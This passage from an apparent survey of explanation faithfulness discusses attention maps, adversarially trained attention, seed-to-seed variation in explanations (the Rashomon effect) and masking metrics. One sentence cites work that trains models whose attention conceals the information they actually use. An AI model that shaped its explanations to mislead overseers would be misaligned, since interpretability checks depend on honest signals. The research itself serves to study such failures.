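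The second test measures how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation, by comparing eight networks that differ only in the random seed. On SST, the attention maps were similar across seeds. On the diabetes task, the maps for negative cases varied widely, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less surprising. This variation is also a reason for caution, because a map that depends on the seed may not apply to another network trained the same way.

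For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network that processes each word separately. They used four kinds of attention weights: uniform weights, weights the network learned itself, weights from the original LSTM, and weights from an "adversary", an LSTM trained for the fourth test to attend to different words from the original LSTM.

| Dataset | Uniform | Learned by the simple network | From the LSTM | From the adversary |
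|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention captures some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on one model. The result is good evidence that the weights contain useful information, but weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM, because a word can help the simple network without having driven the LSTM's decision. The LSTM also processes the whole text before it sets its weights, so the weights could encode part of its prediction, much as a trained selector can encode a class in the shape of a mask. Processing the whole text does not automatically have this effect, since the adversary did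 so too and its weights mostly helped far less.

The adversary comes from the fourth test, which answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection. They trained a whole new network $a$ to copy the outputs of the original network $b$ while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

KL also measures how far two distributions differ, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes the new network's attention further from the original's. With $\lambda$ at zero, the new network only copied the original's outputs, and its attention still differed by a JSD of 0.04 to 0.10. With larger values, Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained networks whose attention differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on the four datasets. Their outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and their F1 scores stayed within 0.01 of the original's. Moving about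 58% of the attention to words that previously had none would produce a divergence of 0.41.

A properly trained network can make nearly the same predictions with different attention, but this is harder to achieve than Jain and Wallace's search suggested, because one set of network weights has to work for every text. On the diabetes task, pushing the divergence to 0.65 reduced F1 to 0.690, but on SST, attention could move almost as far as the measure allows with little further change in the outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier results a considerable exaggeration, but they agreed that researchers looking for one true, faithful account of a model in its attention should pause.

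Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubt that this fourth test can show much. The new network has to copy the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may lead it to learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention. Without knowing which words are good reasons for a label, nobody can tell whether a large divergence means that the attention is misleading or that a second reasonable explanation exists.

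### What substitution and retraining can establish

In two experiments, uniform attention lowered an LSTM's score less when the model was trained with it than when it was imposed after training. Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM, trained with uniform attention from the start, lost 2.3 points of F1 (out of 100) on IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder trained a very similar LSTM with ordinary attention and made the weights uniform only afterwards, and it lost 10.0 points. On the anaemia task, the losses were 3.9 and 21.6 points respectively. Both experiments used the same uniform weights, but only in the first could the other layers adapt to them. A large loss after substitution therefore does not prove that a task needs attention. The original network may also have relied on its attention weights even if a network retrained with uniform weights loses little.

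Jain and Wallace's search and their random shuffling also test different things. For example, a 20-word review might contain "awful" and "dreadful", which each contribute −3 per unit of attention, while the other 18 words contribute nothing. The network gives 0.8 of its attention to "awful" and spreads the rest evenly. Swapping the weights of "awful" and "dreadful" leaves the output unchanged, so a search will find an alternative attention map even though the output depends heavily on attention. A random shuffle, however, moves the large weight to a neutral word in 90% of cases, which raises the probability of "positive" from 0.08 to 0.48.

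If recurrent layers have instead spread the verdict over the whole text, so that each of the 20 words contributes about −2.4, no choice of weights can change the output much. Shuffling the weights shows this too. The attention map then shows weights that barely affect the prediction. The shuffling results are the stronger part of Jain and Wallace's case because they describe the final step of the network that people actually use, even though that network would never produce the shuffled weights itself.

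The importance of such a result depends on how faithfulness is defined. Madsen and colleagues accept only changes that training has prepared a model for, which excludes shuffling weights or setting them to zero. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights partly to keep the attention layer from producing unusually small outputs that the final layer had never encountered in training.

Retraining avoids this problem, but the adversary is a second network, so its attention does not show that the original network's map is wrong. Both maps could be faithful to their own networks, or neither could. The IMDB adversary that supplied weights for the third test had an F1 of 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with those weights, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights. The adversary could evidently classify reviews without attending to informative words, because its hidden states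 carried the information anyway.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that people can also train a model so that its attention looks unrelated to the information it uses.

### Training networks to depend on their attention

If the hidden states are the problem, a different training method might fix it. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_m$ of a text are by their conicity, the average cosine between each of them and their mean $\bar h$:

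$$\mathrm{conicity}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\cos(h_i,\bar h)$$

A conicity of 1 means that all hidden states point in the same direction, so different attention weights produce similar averages. Ordinary LSTMs had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 on 14 datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions. On Yelp reviews, these LSTMs gave 28.6% of their attention to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the tokens.

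Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. One changes the LSTM so that each hidden state is at right angles to the mean of the earlier ones. The other, the Diversity LSTM, keeps the architecture and adds conicity to the training loss. On IMDB, the Diversity LSTM reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on CNN questions but rose on some other tasks.

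The new networks generally changed their decisions after fewer attention weights were removed in Serrano and Smith's test, and shuffling their attention changed the output more. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell to 3.1%. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the attention maps, with three judging each example. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72% of Yelp reviews and 62% of SNLI examples, but these preferences measure only plausibility.

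Tutek and Šnajder instead tried to keep each hidden state close to its own word. A classifier has no reason to remember individual words once it has worked out the answer, so they gave it one. In the version they call tying, the loss includes a penalty for the distance between a word's hidden state $h_t$ and its embedding $e_t$, averaged over the $T$ words of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

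The number $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, the network also predicts masked words. The table shows F1 on a 0–100 scale, averaged over five runs, and the drop in F1 from shuffling the trained attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Loss when shuffled | With tying | Loss when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
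| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |

To see why, Tutek and Šnajder passed each hidden state through the output layer separately, as if it had all the attention. For one SST example, nearly every word in the ordinary network gave about the same probability as the full sentence. With tying, neutral words gave probabilities close to 0.5.

These networks clearly depend more on their attention, but dependence is only part of faithfulness. In the earlier example "nice but slow", the classifier gives most of its attention to "but", which contributes nothing directly. Shuffling those weights would change the output considerably, yet the map would still give "but" too much credit. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof. In a preliminary check with more layers, ordinary LSTMs became even less sensitive to their attention. On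 IMDB, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

All these remedies produce retrained models, so their attention does not explain the decisions of an LSTM already in use.

### Attention in large language models

Results on small recurrent networks may not hold for today's language models, which have dozens of attention layers and use attention as their main way of moving information between words. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the 2019 question in models that generate text, using GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights.

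Dangal and Shakya left the models' weights unchanged and added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in all layers and heads. Later layers worked with the altered features, whereas Jain and Wallace's substitution affected only the last step of a small network. Attention to the chosen tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This had no measurable effect on GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, and the effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. The larger LLaMA model showed signs of harm, but this is based on only two runs.

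When Dangal and Shakya replaced the prepositions themselves before a target word, OPT-1.3B's probability for that word fell by 0.088 on average. At most distances, it fell more than when they replaced other words. They conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states rather than through the amount of attention they receive. The experiment supports a more limited conclusion, because the shift in attention was modest and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions away, whereas they found no effect from it at distances of 40 to 90.

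Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention as an explanation more directly. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

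Across seven language models of up to 8 billion weights and four English tasks, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of 28 combinations. Attention's win rate fell below 50% in four combinations, and that of gradients in 14. This reverses the usual ranking from 2019, though the test is also different. The results for attention ranged from 44% for GPT-2 on IMDB to 95% for Qwen 2.5 on the same reviews, so a good result for one model is little guide to another. They also depended on how the other tokens were removed. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored 86.4% when those tokens were deleted but 42.6% when words from other texts replaced them. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between win rates and how well the explanations matched passages that people had marked as reasons.

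One difficulty is combining hundreds of attention heads into one map. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes an example in which the model Phi-3.5-mini is given a report on an American football game and lists the lengths of three field goals. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words.

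Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a source $s$, such as a sentence in the prompt, is a weighted sum of the attention that the source receives from each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$:

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

AT2 learns the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ by removing random groups of sources from training examples and recording how the probability of the model's answer changes. The language model stays frozen, so AT2 is a very small trained explainer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as methods that perform many removals for every new example, with a fraction of the computation, even where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same kind of features for a model that reasons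 about images. An estimator predicts each image region's effect from 1,152 attention values, one for each of the 36 heads in each of the 32 layers.

Attention in these models thus contains a good deal of information about what influenced an answer, but researchers needed removal experiments to find out which heads carry it. The scores are also based on those experiments' definition of influence.

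Similar attention in two models does not show that they rely on the same parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Attention-based scores agreed strongly across models, but the effects of removing parts of the input did not. Wiegreffe and Pinter had shown the opposite case with adversarially trained models, whose attention differed while their predictions stayed nearly the same. The results in *Surrogate Fidelity* also depended on how attention was summarised. Scores based on the mean and the maximum over heads correlated with each other, but attention rollout was almost unrelated to both.

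*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing language models further so that they use as few attention connections between tokens as possible without predicting text much worse. GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections after this training, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, an open language model, used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. A connection with a weight of exactly zero carries no information between its two tokens, whereas one with a small softmax weight can still carry some. The resulting map of connections does not show what the remaining ones contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the main limitation of this approach. The sparse map describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

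## Why an explanation of a retrained model does not carry over to the original

An explanation of a retrained model may also be correct for the original, but equal accuracy does not show that it is. RISE and LIME depend on how a model maps inputs, including masked ones, to outputs. Attention maps and Grad-CAM also depend on the model's internal features. Models with the same accuracy can differ in both respects, because accuracy is only the share of test inputs a model classifies correctly. For example, two classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of the test inputs if their mistakes are on different inputs.

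Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how often networks that differed only in the random seed disagreed in their predictions. On German Credit, a small dataset for predicting credit risk, at least two of 24 networks disagreed on 57% of the test applicants. On six other datasets, the share was between 4% and 10% of test inputs.

A retrained model may match the original's output on every test input and still respond differently to altered inputs. Many explanation methods and masking tests use altered inputs, such as half-hidden photographs or reviews with words missing, which ordinary test data do not contain.

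### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a model has to recognise ships, and every ship photograph comes from an agency that watermarks its pictures. Feature $a$ measures the watermark, feature $b$ measures the ship, and the two are equal throughout the data. Three models can then make identical predictions.

| Model | Output for $a=b=1$ | Gradient for $a$ and $b$ | Output for $a=0$, $b=1$ |
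|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| $2b$ | 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| $a+b$ | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

No test on the original data can tell these models apart, however large the dataset. But erasing the watermark reduces the first model's output to zero, leaves the second's unchanged and halves the third's. So "only the watermark matters" is a faithful explanation of the first model but a false one of the second.

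The starting weights alone can decide which model training produces. If the model is $w_a a+w_b b$, the correct output is $y$ and the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a}=(f-y)\,a,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_b}=(f-y)\,b$$

The gradients for the two weights are equal whenever $a=b$, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. Starting weights of 1 and −1 lead to the model $2a$, −1 and 1 lead to $2b$, and 0 and 0 lead to $a+b$. A different training procedure can remove the ambiguity. For example, a small penalty on the squares of the weights favours $a+b$, because its squared weights add up to 2, while those of each of the other two models add up to 4.

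An explanation can therefore transfer if the original and the retrained model both happen to be $2a$. But knowing that both predict well is not enough to tell whether they are the same function, so the claim that an explanation transfers needs its own evidence.

### Equal labels and equal scores

Two models can assign the same label to every possible input and still have different gradient-based explanations. Black and colleagues prove that for any classifier with two classes, another exists that assigns identical labels but has almost arbitrary gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. They construct it by taking an unrelated function and shifting it up by a constant wherever the original outputs "yes" and down by a constant wherever it outputs "no". Shifting a function by a constant does not change its gradient.

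For example, a lender's model might approve everyone who earns more than 50,000, with a score that rises with income. A second model could approve the same people, but with a score that changes only with age except near the income threshold. For most applicants, a gradient map would give all the importance to income in the first model and to age in the second, although age never changes a decision. The second map would be correct about how the score varies, but it would mislead an applicant who asks why they were approved. Two models can therefore have different gradient maps even when they make decisions on the same grounds.

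If two models give the same score for every possible input, their input gradients are the same, and so are their RISE and LIME explanations if both use the same masks. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) discuss implementation invariance, a proposed requirement that models whose outputs always agree should receive identical explanations. Others object that two different algorithms can reach the same result, and that explanations of how they work should then differ. Attention maps describe internal steps, so they can differ even between models that give the same output for every input.

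### The Rashomon effect

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), the name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), and the statistician Leo Breiman introduced it into modelling in 2001. The film shows one crime from four perspectives (*Can we Agree?*, 2023).

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, give a common formal definition. If $\ell(f)$ is the expected loss of a model $f$, the Rashomon set contains every model in a family $\mathcal F$ whose expected loss exceeds that of a reference model $f_0$ by at most $\epsilon$:

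$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \ell(f)-\ell(f_0)\le\epsilon\}$$

In practice, researchers estimate the loss on held-out data. The definition covers only average performance, so models in the set may disagree on individual inputs. Other work uses the term more narrowly, for models that make similar predictions on the same input but give different importance to its features.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that researchers can now list or represent whole Rashomon sets for decision trees and some other simple models. For neural networks, they usually train the same network many times and study the resulting sample. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that established measures of faithfulness typically evaluate a single model, so a good score on one member of the set leaves the others untested.

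### Training the same network again

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks repeatedly on MNIST handwritten digits and on chest X-rays. They kept the same architecture and training images and changed only the random seed, the order of the images or the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They explained each network with SHAP or with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

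To compare two networks, Watson and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation map came from. If this classifier's accuracy is $M_{ab}$ for networks $a$ and $b$, the consistency over $n$ pairs is

$$C=1-\frac1n\sum_{(a,b)}2\,\lvert M_{ab}-0.5\rvert$$

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and gives a consistency of 1. For one pair of digit networks that differed only in the seed, the classifier's accuracy was 97.3%, so their consistency is 1 − 2 × 0.473 = 0.054.

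This measure is strict in one respect, because a tiny difference between two networks' maps can reduce the consistency to 0 if it is regular. Suppose the maps are identical except that one corner pixel always scores 0 in the first network's maps and 0.01 in the second's. People would see no difference, but a classifier could separate the maps perfectly, and the consistency would be 0. The measure is lenient in another respect, because the classifier receives one map at a time and never compares the two maps of the same image. If one network highlighted the left half of half the images and the right half of the others, and the second network did the reverse, the two collections of maps could be indistinguishable. The consistency would then be 1, even though the networks highlighted opposite halves of every image.

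| Model | Data | Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | SHAP | 99.4% | 0 |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 75.7% | 0.17 |

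Watson and colleagues summarise their results as an average consistency of about 33% for deep networks and 94% for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. These figures come from different data, the 33% from X-ray networks explained with SHAP and the 94% from MNIST. On MNIST, single networks scored at most 7%, so the gap on the same data is even wider. The support vector machine is stable because its training problem has essentially one best solution. That stability does not make its explanations more faithful, and it was less accurate than the networks.

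On the X-rays, the maps differed in the lungs and heart and also in the background. Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks rather than the explanation methods. Consistency correlated only weakly with two measures of explanation quality (0.4 and −0.3), but this does not rule out poor explanations as a contributing cause. More direct evidence comes from the internal features of digit networks trained with different seeds. Their last layers ended up very similar, but a middle layer differed considerably. The similarity in the last layers fits with the networks' similar predictions, while the difference in the middle layer could lead to different maps.

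Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the starting weights in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three datasets of numerical measurements and 20 LSTMs on news articles, using the same data in the same order for every model trained on a given dataset. They kept only models within 5% of the best one's accuracy and compared two models' explanations only where both chose the same label. The models' outputs differed by at most 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

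The highest-ranked features differed a great deal between models in nearly all cases. When Müller and colleagues instead measured the distance between raw scores, the scores from gradient methods differed little between models on the simpler numerical datasets. Whether two models seem to agree therefore depends partly on the measure.

LIME and SHAP rely on random samples, so their explanations can vary between runs on the same model. The study also measured this variation and found that some models needed up to 12 times as many samples as others before their explanations settled. Without this check, sampling noise could be mistaken for a difference between models. A sample size that is enough for the original model may also be too small for its retrained version.

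Müller and colleagues conclude that reusing one model's explanation for another "is not possible". This is a sensible rule for critical uses, but it is too strong as a general claim because some models in their results have similar explanations. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that similar performance does not justify reusing an explanation.

### Two hundred versions of CamemBERT

Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights, to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They did this 200 times, starting from the same pretrained weights and using the same 8,000 articles. Each run had a different seed, which determined the starting weights of the new output layers, the order of the articles and the dropout.

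The 200 models' accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Bogaert and colleagues selected the 100 with the closest accuracies, from 95.0% to 95.7%. They found no statistically significant difference even between the best and worst of these, so they treated the models as equivalent. They also made a second selection of the 100 most accurate models and again found no significant difference.

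They then used Chefer and colleagues' relevance method for transformers to explain the predictions for two short news passages. For each passage, they split the 100 explanations into two groups of 50, paired each explanation in one group with one in the other, and correlated their token scores. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty.

| Models | Correlation, first passage | Correlation, second passage |
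|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 with the closest accuracies | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Selecting models of equal accuracy hardly changed the agreement between their explanations. If each token's score is the sum of a part that all models share and a part that depends on the seed, the correlation between two models' scores is the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared part. Under this assumption, the seed accounts for about 85% of the variation in the first passage and 60% in the second.

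For one news article that all the models classified correctly, two seeds produced maps that emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses. A third seed's map emphasised political actors, such as the government and the European Union. A journalist who saw only the third map would form quite a different idea of how the classifier works from one who saw only one of the others.

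The correlations come from one task, one explanation method and only two passages of about 50 tokens each. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be partly unfaithful, since one score per token may be too simple a format for such a model. Some of the variation would then come from the explanations and not from the models' use of the text. They also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportion of adjectives. Its training always reaches the same solution, so its explanations never vary, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

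An explanation can vary between training runs without being faulty. In *Responsibility*, Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) explain a decision by showing the training example that most changed the network's most active weight. They expect this example to differ with each training run and consider that a strength, because the explanation reflects how a particular model was trained. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention maps also vary between seeds. Trained explainers can vary even when the classifier they explain stays frozen.

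### Opposite maps in vision transformers

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) examines patch decoding, a simple way to interpret a vision transformer. A classifier's final layer normally turns the class token's features into class scores. Patch decoding applies the same layer to the features of each image patch, which gives every patch a score for a class such as "elephant". Users expect the patches on the elephant to score high. The paper calls the resulting map of scores aligned if the object's patches score higher on average than the background, and inverted if they score lower.

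Most of the existing classifiers tested produced aligned maps, but the architecture did not guarantee this. A standard ViT-B/16 had aligned maps for 98.4% of images, while a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (a method that looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss) had them for only 6.4%. Almost all the classifiers were more than 88% accurate. A team that replaced the first ViT-B/16 with the second could get maps that highlight the background instead of the object, without much change in accuracy.

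To test the effect of the seed, Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images in which the object was a patch of 8 by 8 pixels on a noisy background. Some models learned to classify the object, and others learned to match each image to its description, a list of numbers. In one matching task, three seeds led to three different patterns. One model's maps were mostly aligned, another's were mostly inverted, and the third's showed no clear preference. The classifiers' patterns also varied with the seed. However, the strength of the object relative to the background made some patterns much more likely than others, so many retrained models did agree.

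A proof for a simplified transformer shows that such differences can exist even if two models always give the same output. The model has one attention layer and $N$ patches, and its value matrix is

$$W_V=(N+1)\,\alpha I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a single number. With suitable settings for the other weights, the model computes the best possible classifier for its task for every $\alpha$ above 0 and every $\alpha$ of −1 or less, with exactly the same class scores each time. The maps are aligned on average if $\alpha$ is positive and inverted if it is negative. As $\alpha$ becomes very large in either direction, the difference between object and background disappears.

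These two models compute the same function, so RISE, LIME and input gradients would give identical explanations for both, and a test that only masks inputs could not distinguish them. A reader would still draw opposite conclusions from their decoded patches about where the evidence lies. Neither map indicates a defective model, but it would be a mistake to assume that a high patch score means the same thing in both.

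The proof covers a toy model, and the seed experiments used small networks and artificial images. Schaffer and colleagues tested only patch decoding and left gradient-based methods to future work, so their results do not measure how much attention maps or Grad-CAM change between seeds. They recommend checking each model for alignment instead of assuming it.

### Cases in which explanations agree

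Training a network again does not always change its explanations much. Black and colleagues compared input-gradient maps across networks and, as a baseline, between different inputs in the same network. The table gives the average share of the top five features that two maps have in common.

| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example removed |
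|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin (drug dosage) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Two networks trained with different seeds shared about four of their top five features on the Adult data, but little more than one on German Credit. That overlap on German Credit was only slightly higher than the overlap between one network's maps for two unrelated applicants. On all five datasets, removing a single training example changed the maps less than changing the seed did.

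The baseline matters even more for images. For photographs of clothing, maps from networks with different seeds had a correlation of 0.61. This is not evidence of agreement between the networks, because the baseline correlation, between maps of different photographs in the same network, was also 0.61. For microscope images of colon tissue, the correlation between networks was 0.92 and the baseline was 0.00, so the networks did respond to similar parts of each image.

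In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to steer a simulated taxi by imitating the same expert, with a different random seed for each network. Using a program that follows every situation the taxi can reach, they confirmed that 82 of the networks behaved identically while completing five jobs.

Many of the 82 networks ranked the ten input features differently, but Gross and colleagues list 21 that had exactly the same ranking as at least one other network. These 21 fall into nine groups, each sharing one ranking. All 21 ranked the same feature first and the same feature fifth, and all ranked the fuel level second or third. They differed mostly in the order of lower-ranked features, such as the coordinates of the passenger's destination.

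The networks behaved identically on five jobs but had not all learned the same function. When Gross and colleagues gave five of these networks seven jobs, one always succeeded, two always failed, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.18. Like the models $2a$ and $2b$, their behaviour differed only in unfamiliar situations. The experiment does not show which differences in the rankings, if any, predicted the failures.

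Spieker and colleagues measured how closely SHAP rankings agreed across models that identify which object caused a car's action in real driving scenes. They tested 100 models built from decision trees and 32 graph neural networks, which process the scene as a network of related objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on the full ranking averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the graph networks. These figures correspond to average rank correlations between pairs of models of about 0.31 and 0.04.

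The models seemed to agree much better on the few most influential features, but the evidence for this is weak. Spieker and colleagues were reassured by kappa values of 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is supposed to mean chance. The version of kappa they cite assumes that chance agreement is always one half, but it is higher here because most of the 42 features fall outside every model's top few. Models that picked their top feature at random would get a kappa of 0.91, and models that picked their top five at random would get 0.58. The colon images and the Adult data are better examples.

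### Evidence that could justify a transfer

The most direct evidence for transferring a RISE explanation is agreement on masked inputs. Suppose the original model $f$ and the retrained model $g$ differ by at most $\delta$ in their scores for every masked version of an image. A pixel's RISE value is an average of such scores, so

$$\lvert S_f(\lambda)-S_g(\lambda)\rvert=\big\lvert\mathbb E[f(I\odot M)-g(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1]\big\rvert\le\delta$$

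If two pixels differ by more than $2\delta$ in the retrained model's map, they must be in the same order in the original's map. In the earlier photograph of a cat, the head had a value of 0.85 and the grass 0.50, so their order would carry over if the two models' scores never differed by more than 0.17 on the masked images.

Gradients have no similar guarantee. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. Attention and patch maps have no such guarantee either, since the models in Schaffer and colleagues' proof agree on every input. Anyone who can run the original on thousands of masked copies of an image can compute its RISE map directly from the results. Such a check is mainly useful on a sample of images, to find out whether explanations of the retrained model that take less computation can stand in for the original's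 on many other images.

Matching attributions are a second kind of evidence. Researchers can apply the same post-hoc method to both models and compare the maps for each input, using maps of different inputs as a baseline. If the original has no attention mechanism, they need to compare the retrained model's attention map with its post-hoc map, and then compare the post-hoc maps of the two models. Even if each comparison gives a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the attention map and the original's post-hoc map could be as low as 0.28. A high correlation would show only that the maps match, so the original's post-hoc map would still have to be faithful.

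A small change to the weights is less direct evidence that two models work the same way. In the ship example, training the model $2a$ further on the same data would leave its reliance on the watermark unchanged, whereas training from new starting weights might not. Black and colleagues' results for networks trained with one example removed also suggest that smaller changes to training tend to preserve explanations better, though they did not relate the maps to the distance between weights. The CamemBERT models show that a shared starting point is not enough to preserve explanations, even when each model makes only two passes over the training data. Even retraining only the last layer can change how a model uses the features it keeps. A large distance between weights also does not prove that two models work differently. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections,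 changes many weights but not the function the model computes.

If the original no longer exists, researchers can still repeat its training with many seeds. Suppose 20 new models all rely mainly on the same feature for a certain prediction. With 95% confidence, at most about 14% of models trained this way would not, so the original probably relied on that feature too. This inference holds only if the new models have the same architecture, data and training settings as the original. Averaging the models' maps, as Black and colleagues did for ensembles, gives a more stable result, but the average describes the ensemble and may differ from any one member's map. Stability across seeds in a new attention model does not support the same inference, because the original had no attention module and so could not have come from the new training procedure.

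## Masking tests, with and without retraining the tested model

Even when maps match across two models, researchers have to check them for faithfulness, usually with a masking test. If they keep the model frozen, they test the right model, but on masked images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining it on masked images prepares it for them, but the test then evaluates a different model.

### Scores from masked images

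Average drop measures how much confidence a model loses when it sees only what the map ranks highest. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its predicted class for the full image $i$, and $q_i$ is its confidence in the same class for the masked image, the average drop over $N$ images is

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;p_i-q_i)}{p_i}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is a drop of 25%, because the model loses a quarter of its original confidence. A rise counts as a drop of zero. Increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which $q_i$ is higher than $p_i$. If confidence goes from 0.50 to 0.70 on a second image and from 0.90 to 0.09 on a third, the average drop for the three images is (25 + 0 + 90) / 3 = 38.3%, and the increase in confidence is 33.3%.

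A map of all ones hides nothing, so it gets the best possible average drop (0%) and the worst possible increase in confidence (also 0%). Ntrougkas and colleagues therefore report both. A mask could still score well on both measures without explaining anything. For example, a mask that barely changed the images might raise confidence slightly for half of them and lower it slightly for the rest.

Ntrougkas and colleagues reduce this risk by also testing with only the top 50% or 15% of pixels visible. Which design looks better can depend on the threshold. When they left out the step in T-TAME's explainer that adds the original features back in, the average drop on ResNet-50 improved from 7.8% to 5.7% with the whole map as a mask, but worsened from 78.6% to 89.3% with 15% of the pixels visible.

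Deletion and insertion follow the model's confidence over many steps. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and compute the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed. A faithful map should make confidence fall quickly, so a small area is better. For example, a photograph of a cat might give these values:

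| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
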